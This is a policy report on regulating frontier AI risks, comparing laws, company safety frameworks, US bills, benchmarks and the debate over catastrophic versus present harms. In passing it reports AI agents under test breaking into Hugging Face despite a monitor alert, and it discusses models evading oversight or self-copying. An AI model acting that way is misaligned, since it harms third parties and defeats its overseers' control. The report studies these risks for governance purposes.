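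| Bias | Possible source of risk | Left out | Named | Developer identifies risks |
| False information | Manipulation only | Left out | Named | Developer identifies risks |
| Legal force | A way to comply with a binding law | Law | Guidance | Law |

A list of four risks is short enough for developers to test for each in depth and for a regulator to tell whether they did. With a list as long as China's, a company may write a paragraph on each risk without studying any properly. The American states can also leave bias to other laws, since an employer who discriminates is liable whatever software it uses. But this argument for a short list is weaker where lawmakers have narrowed those other laws, as in Colorado, or postponed them, as in the EU.

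### What companies promised in Seoul

Most of these laws build on safety frameworks that companies had already begun to write. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

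A typical framework consists of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must add certain filters and protect the model against certain kinds of thieves. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on safeguards under rules like these in 2025, before the EU's duties applied.

Companies also decide which risks their frameworks cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks and said it would address it through its usage rules and other measures. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably differed more about what a framework is for than about the evidence.

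### How well the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion:

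| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibility | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is the study's most useful result because a company can't easily argue that a practice is impossible when a competitor has adopted it, whereas it can dismiss a comparison with nuclear power as unfair to a young industry. The gap is widest for governance, which a company can improve without any scientific advance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

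Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many promised to avoid "severe" or "unacceptable" risks without giving a measurable condition. Several judged their risks against their competitors'. If each company accepts any risk that a rival already accepts, one lax release can lower the standard for all of them. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had predicted. For loss of control, they mostly described research plans instead of safeguards.

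The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark, which SaferAI's own staff helped to devise. Other graders might weight the criteria differently, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also graded written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Even a detailed promise may be a bad one. The scores date from 2025, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not hold companies to their frameworks, but weak evidence about which company was safest.

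SB 53 may encourage vague promises. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used such wording before the law took effect. A regulator could discourage it by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, as the EU Code does.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

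Most countries have to deal with models built elsewhere. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Canada. They counted France and Canada in this group because, by outside estimates, Mistral AI and Cohere trained their models with less computation than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They read each jurisdiction's laws, guidance and strategies and sorted the provisions into four areas: risk assessment, testing, bans and incident reporting. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provisions.

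Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have them in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to have their models tested.

The bans address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. For example, a country may forbid people to make fake sexual images without restricting models that readily produce them. Rules on CBRN uplift and loss of control are mostly useful if they cover what a model can do, because a ban on using AI to start a pandemic adds little to existing law and would apply too late.

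The best argument against more such rules is that they won't work. Leicht believes that countries without a frontier developer can't do much to constrain one, and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. A related argument is that a company can meet stricter rules cheaply by giving regulators in one market extra documents while selling the same model everywhere. Others reply that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Since building a separate model for each market would be expensive, a company that signs the Code is likely to apply those measures worldwide.

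Both sides may be right about different duties. A company can write a risk report for one country only, but it would have to maintain two versions of a model to make it less able to design a virus in the EU and leave it unchanged in Kenya. It can filter answers by country, so some safeguards can also vary. Small countries would gain most by asking for test results that the EU already requires, because sharing them takes the developer little extra work and the request doesn't depend on threatening to ban its model.

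### Washington's unpublished framework

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in 2025, but his administration later set up its own reviews of frontier models. A 2026 order asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether companies could refuse in practice.

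CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. Officials described its outline to a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Campaign groups asked for the rest in an open letter, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under freedom of information law. The government then released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw the records, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

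Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed test for biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon. Neither reason applies to the list of risks or to the rules for deciding whether a model passes. Unless officials publish both, outsiders can't tell whether they test for loss of control or only for weapons and cyberattacks, or whether they treat every company alike.

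Compton reported that technology executives signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, after a White House summit, alongside the order on the term "super intelligence". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect put the administration's present approach into law. If so, the reviews are voluntary mainly in name, and companies face something like a licensing system without published criteria or a clear right of appeal.

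### Proposed hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would have NIST and other US agencies define a public scale of hazard levels for models within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank supervisors do, with full access to models and facilities. Their work would be limited to national security, so it would not cover bias or false information.

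The proposal is modeled on nuclear safety categories and laboratory biosafety levels. A laboratory that handles the Ebola virus must work at the highest biosafety level, with sealed suits and filtered air, and its director can't choose a lower one. Under a similar scale for AI, someone outside the company would decide which safeguards are enough, which would fill a gap in the NIST framework and SB 53.

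The analogy is weaker on measurement. Scientists know how Ebola spreads and how often it kills, and a stored sample doesn't become more dangerous because someone has written better instructions for it. But a model's abilities can increase after release when users connect it to new tools. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to an earlier plan for federal rules. It pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN ability, cyber ability or loss of control, and that officials would have to develop them with the companies they were measuring. It also warned against cancelling state laws before the federal system could work.

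Under the November proposal, agencies would check the levels against real incidents. That should work for cyberattacks, but much less well for loss of control and biological weapons, where the top levels would have no comparable incidents. Regulators could still begin with rough levels and correct them, as long as they put a model in the higher level when they are unsure.

### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers had already begun to respond to the summer's break-ins. On 23 July two members of the House introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*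 (2026) reported that in September senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

By December there were three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

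| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards; make developers liable when models harm others through unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

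The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to loss of control. It would let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which might rule out fully automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, when several new generations of models will probably have replaced the ones it was written for.

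At least one federal proposal covers more than catastrophic risks. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). None of these federal proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

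### Does naming a risk change what companies test?

Prandi and colleagues examined how well popular benchmarks covered the abilities and behaviours listed in the EU Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to classify each question by which of the Code's categories it tested. They checked the model's classifications against human ratings of 597 questions.

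On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model made things up and 31.2% tested whether it performed reliably, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own, all of which matter for loss of control.

The finding is less alarming than it sounds. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as history and law that was not designed to detect agents escaping control. The researchers left out specialised tests, including one for biological risks that their survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Loss of control is also hard to test with written questions. To find out whether an agent will evade oversight, testers have to give it a task, tools and an opportunity to do so, then watch what it does. Developers have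 run small experiments like this since GPT-4.

The study also came out in 2025, too early to show whether the Code had changed anything. It does show that a company can't meet the Code by reporting its scores on the usual benchmarks. Public tests were almost entirely missing for one of the four named risks. Bias is not among the four, though companies can test for it with one of the six benchmarks, which has 58,492 questions on social bias alone.

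Naming a risk has clearly changed what companies write. Twelve companies published frameworks after Seoul, and signatories of the Code must explain their decisions on all four risks to the AI Office. It has probably changed some testing too, although companies were already studying weapons and cyberattacks before any law required it, in part because they were concerned themselves and faced the threat of regulation. The laws have had less effect on when a company must stop, which matters most.

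Outside evaluators could provide better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both giving them more work. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. A company that pays its evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see can influence the result without asking for a favourable one. California and dozens of countries are interested in making AI audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), though lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves.

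A fairer test of the Code would compare companies' safety reports from before and after August 2025. If tests for loss of control and manipulation became more thorough while tests for risks the Code does not name stayed the same, the Code would be a likely cause. If both improved equally, or if Meta, which did not sign, improved as much as the companies that did, better science or public pressure would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would also need to include releases that a company delayed or cancelled because of a test result, since a company can test for a risk thoroughly and release the model anyway.

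## Whether catastrophic risks displace present harms

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect catastrophic risks, while the EU's rules on biased hiring tools have been delayed until December 2027. Critics had been warning since 2023 that talk of future disasters would draw attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

### The displacement argument and its supporters

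The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and the public have limited attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Catastrophic risks are taking a growing share of both.
3. Present harms, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, therefore get less.
4. The companies that cause the present harms benefit.

The journal *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* the same year that AI companies use "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists other supporters of the argument, including *Gender Shades* co-author Timnit Gebru, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.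 The philosopher David Thorstad adds that politicians benefit too, because a future danger distracts voters from problems the politicians have failed to solve.

A House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article similarly argues that people in rich countries worry about extinction while people in poorer countries already live with harms such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

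### How well each step holds up

The claim about limited resources is true of any one agency in any one year. A tester who spends March on biological weapons can't spend it on hiring tools. The claim is less true of a whole government, which can fund work on a new risk with new money or with money from areas unrelated to AI. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Some work addresses both. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that dealing with present concerns would also reduce longer-term dangers. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

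Official documents now give more space to catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report dropped its headings on bias and privacy, and discrimination is not among the four risks in the EU's code of practice. But the space a risk gets in documents is a poor measure of the money or staff devoted to it.

The most important step in the displacement argument is the claim that present harms get less attention because catastrophic risks get more. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of this. California's governor had signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can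 check these facts.

The bigger problem is that the evidence is out of date. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk, President Trump has revoked Biden's order, and Colorado has repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Protections against present harms did weaken in 2025 and 2026, but there is little evidence that concern about catastrophic risks was the cause, as the displacement argument requires. Most of these changes would probably have happened without any warnings about extinction, because the Trump administration objected to diversity policies and to what it called censorship, Colorado faced a lawsuit from xAI, and the EU's technical standards were not ready.

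The claim that companies benefit from attention to catastrophic risks is the critics' weakest, at least as they usually put it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have generally downplayed their dangers, and that frightening the public invites regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning officials about risks. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is eager to advertise danger, although a company might want to talk about risk on its own terms.

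The companies that warn of catastrophe are often not the ones causing present harms. Rules on catastrophic risk apply to a handful of developers, while employers, landlords and small software vendors are responsible for many biased decisions. A vendor of CV-scoring software may gain if regulators focus on catastrophic risk, but it did not start the warnings about extinction. A developer can also gain if regulators focus on present harms instead. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta later refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice.

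### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether fear of an AI catastrophe reduces concern about its immediate harms. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

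The items on extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

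In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third study found no such effect.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes another out of people's minds. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited budgets between risks, even if people can be very worried about several at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

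### Britain's institute changes "safety" to "security"

The UK's AI Safety Institute is the best test of displacement inside a single institution. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

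Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. That is hard to reconcile with his written statement to the UK Parliament, in which he said that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", and that his own department dealt with bias. Sunak had named bias as part of the institute's job. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the experts who said they were deeply concerned.

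The institute dropped its work on a present harm while keeping its work on catastrophic ones, which supports the displacement argument. But it also took on other present harms. Kyle's letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025) lists fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons. The institute set up a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Ministers dropped the politically disputed harms and kept those that police and security agencies deal with.

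### The complaint from the other side

Some people who worry about extinction had argued that social harms did not belong under "AI safety". Albergotti (2024) reported their complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, published by the news site Semafor in March. The term had once belonged to a small group concerned with catastrophe, but it had come to include biased algorithms and the diversity of AI-generated pictures. Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and one person at a meeting of White House advisers feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI".

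Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for many years, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. He suspected that some people were broadening the term "AI safety" deliberately to stop work on preventing extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested only that people name the danger they mean, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compared AI safety with workplace safety, pointing out that the US agency that protects workers from injury isn't also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

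Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an AI bill of rights at the White House, replied that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British had tried to narrow it. Both American parties also worried about many of the social harms, such as fraud against old people. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, likewise argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

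The complaint has proved only half right. The Trump administration attacked the social part of the agenda but kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so including social harms did not end the rest of the work. The workplace comparison is a good reason to divide the work among agencies, but only if another agency takes on what the first one drops. In US banking, examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact, and no federal agency has clearly taken over.

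### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

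For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

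| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

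Without new measures, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The five were three from the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Unfair discrimination is neither in the top five nor among the five risks that stayed above 10%. These results are weak evidence of how much discrimination there is now, because the scale counts "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" only as level three and reserves the catastrophic level for systemic oppression across the world. One participant expected mostly level-three harm from biased hiring, credit and health care decisions, with some risk of worse. Another pointed to a very grave harm that is already happening, the use of AI by governments against minorities such as the Uyghurs.

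The study's findings don't divide neatly into future and present dangers either, since false information is among the top five risks. When all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as real frequencies. Their participants are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% were from Europe or North America. The examples of catastrophe aren't equivalent, since a permanent global dictatorship might be far worse than a $100 billion loss. Some of the 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added up. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of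 one million. This must explain part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

The researchers also didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. A government deciding where to spend money needs that information at least as much as a ranking of dangers.

### What the incident records show

Records of actual events do not rely on guesses, but they also have gaps. The OECD's monitor collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The total for the first eight months of 2026 was more than 4,600, a rate of about 6,900 a year.

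The reports cover deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions, which supports the critics' claim that present harms are real and varied. Software finds and sorts the articles, and the total also rises when journalists write more about AI or the OECD changes how it collects reports, so the reports don't show that AI did 70% more harm in 2025 than in 2024. Voice-cloning fraud is newsworthy, but the monitor probably misses most cases in which a biased model rejects an applicant, because applicants usually don't know why they were rejected and have nothing to tell a reporter.

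### A ranking that depends on one unknown number

Suppose an official has to decide which of two dangers to address first. In one, landlords use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 20,000 would-be tenants a year, and each loses $2,000 in higher rent, repeated application fees and temporary housing. That loss of $40 million a year is almost certain. The other danger is an AI catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Its expected loss is 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year, so the catastrophe ranks first.

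The official got the 0.1% from an expert, and another expert could easily be ten times higher or lower:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss | Compared with the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | 25 times as large |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 2.5 times as large |
| 0.01% | $10 million | A quarter as large |

The two dangers are equal if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.04%, or one catastrophe in 2,500 years. As with engineered pandemics, the official can't learn from history whether the true chance is higher or lower. She would need about 7,500 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that it was lower. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance over five years, is about 4.7% a year, which would make the catastrophe more than 100 times as important as the screening tool. But that figure wouldn't settle the question, because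 it is also a summary of opinions.

The ranking also depends on how she groups the harms. Three such screening tools would together cost tenants $120 million a year, and if she counted them as one harm, bias would rank first at the original 0.1%.

Even with a correct ranking, she wouldn't know where to spend. Suppose a $5 million programme of audits would halve the wrongful rejections and save tenants $20 million a year. To do as much good against the catastrophe, the same $5 million would have to cut its probability from 0.1% to 0.08%. She could check whether the audits had worked by counting the rejections a year later, but she could never observe a fall of 0.02 percentage points in the probability of the catastrophe.

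### What the sum leaves out

The sum gives every dollar the same weight. For a family without savings, losing $2,000 can mean weeks living in a car or a shelter. A $100 billion loss would average about $300 per American, though it wouldn't fall evenly. The people with the least would probably find it hardest to recover from a catastrophe too.

Rights can't be added to a total of harms, as Kaminski's objection to such totals implies. That is a strong reason not to weigh tenants' protection against the risk of a catastrophe. A court can hear a rejected tenant's case without first deciding how likely an engineered pandemic is.

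Irreversibility is an argument for giving catastrophic risks priority. A landlord can pay compensation, and a country can rebuild after losing $100 billion, roughly the damage from the costliest American hurricanes, but nobody can compensate a million dead people or restore human control over AI if it is permanently lost. For such disasters, $100 billion is only a placeholder, and a large enough figure would make even a tiny probability decisive. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to take the danger seriously, but almost any conclusion can follow from the figure someone chooses.

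One option is to match each danger to a suitable response instead of ranking the dangers. The World Internet Conference sorts situations by how urgent they are and how far-reaching and reversible the damage would be. Harm that is frequent but limited calls for quick correction and help for the people affected, which suits the screening tool. Harm that could be vast and permanent calls for tests before release and a way to shut the system down. Neither response requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. But the scheme has no numerical thresholds, and a minister can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between the two kinds of harm.

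### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who examined AI's use in elections, reject this kind of calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also expect people to stay in control of AI.

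They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of past events or a precise model. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen. They say catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss.

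"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power are far more important than catastrophic risks. This claim is stronger than the displacement argument because it would hold even if there were unlimited money to address both.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Some measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a healthy free press. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by paying for research on how criminals really use AI.

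Other measures involve a choice between risks. Requiring a licence to build powerful models might help contain a dangerous one, but it would also leave fewer developers, each with more power, and make everyone depend on the same few models. A single flaw could then affect all their users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose most attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI. They add that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

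### How the essay looks after 2026

The summer's break-ins are the most serious challenge to the essay, which argues that a system has to perform well in unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In the essay's example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the damage happened during the trial stage. Staff also let the test continue after a monitoring tool issued an alert in June.

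The essay also attributes most of AI's risks to customers' use of it rather than to its development, and so argues for rules on use. But no customer was using the agents in that test, so a rule for hospitals or banks would not have applied to them.

The essay predicts that automated searches for software flaws will tend to favour defenders against cyberattacks. That may still prove right over several years, but the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks suggests that attackers are benefiting more for now.

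The speed of adoption is weaker evidence against the essay. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by the World Internet Conference, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. A respondent could say yes if just one team used a chatbot every week. The essay had already warned that the number of users shows little about how much they use AI or what they trust it with.

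Other events of 2026 fit the essay well, since people stopped the agents and slow social harms may be growing. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

By the essay's standard, the break-ins were the kind of observation that can make a risk less speculative. But because people regained control, the true risk of a permanent loss of control could still be zero. Resilience offers the least protection against a permanent loss, because it depends on somebody being able to repair the damage.

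More evidence would help in dealing with both present harms and catastrophic risks, but it is much harder to get for catastrophic risks. An auditor with access to landlords' records could learn in a few weeks whether a tenant-screening tool wrongly rejects applicants. Nobody knows how long it would take to learn whether a 0.1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is right.
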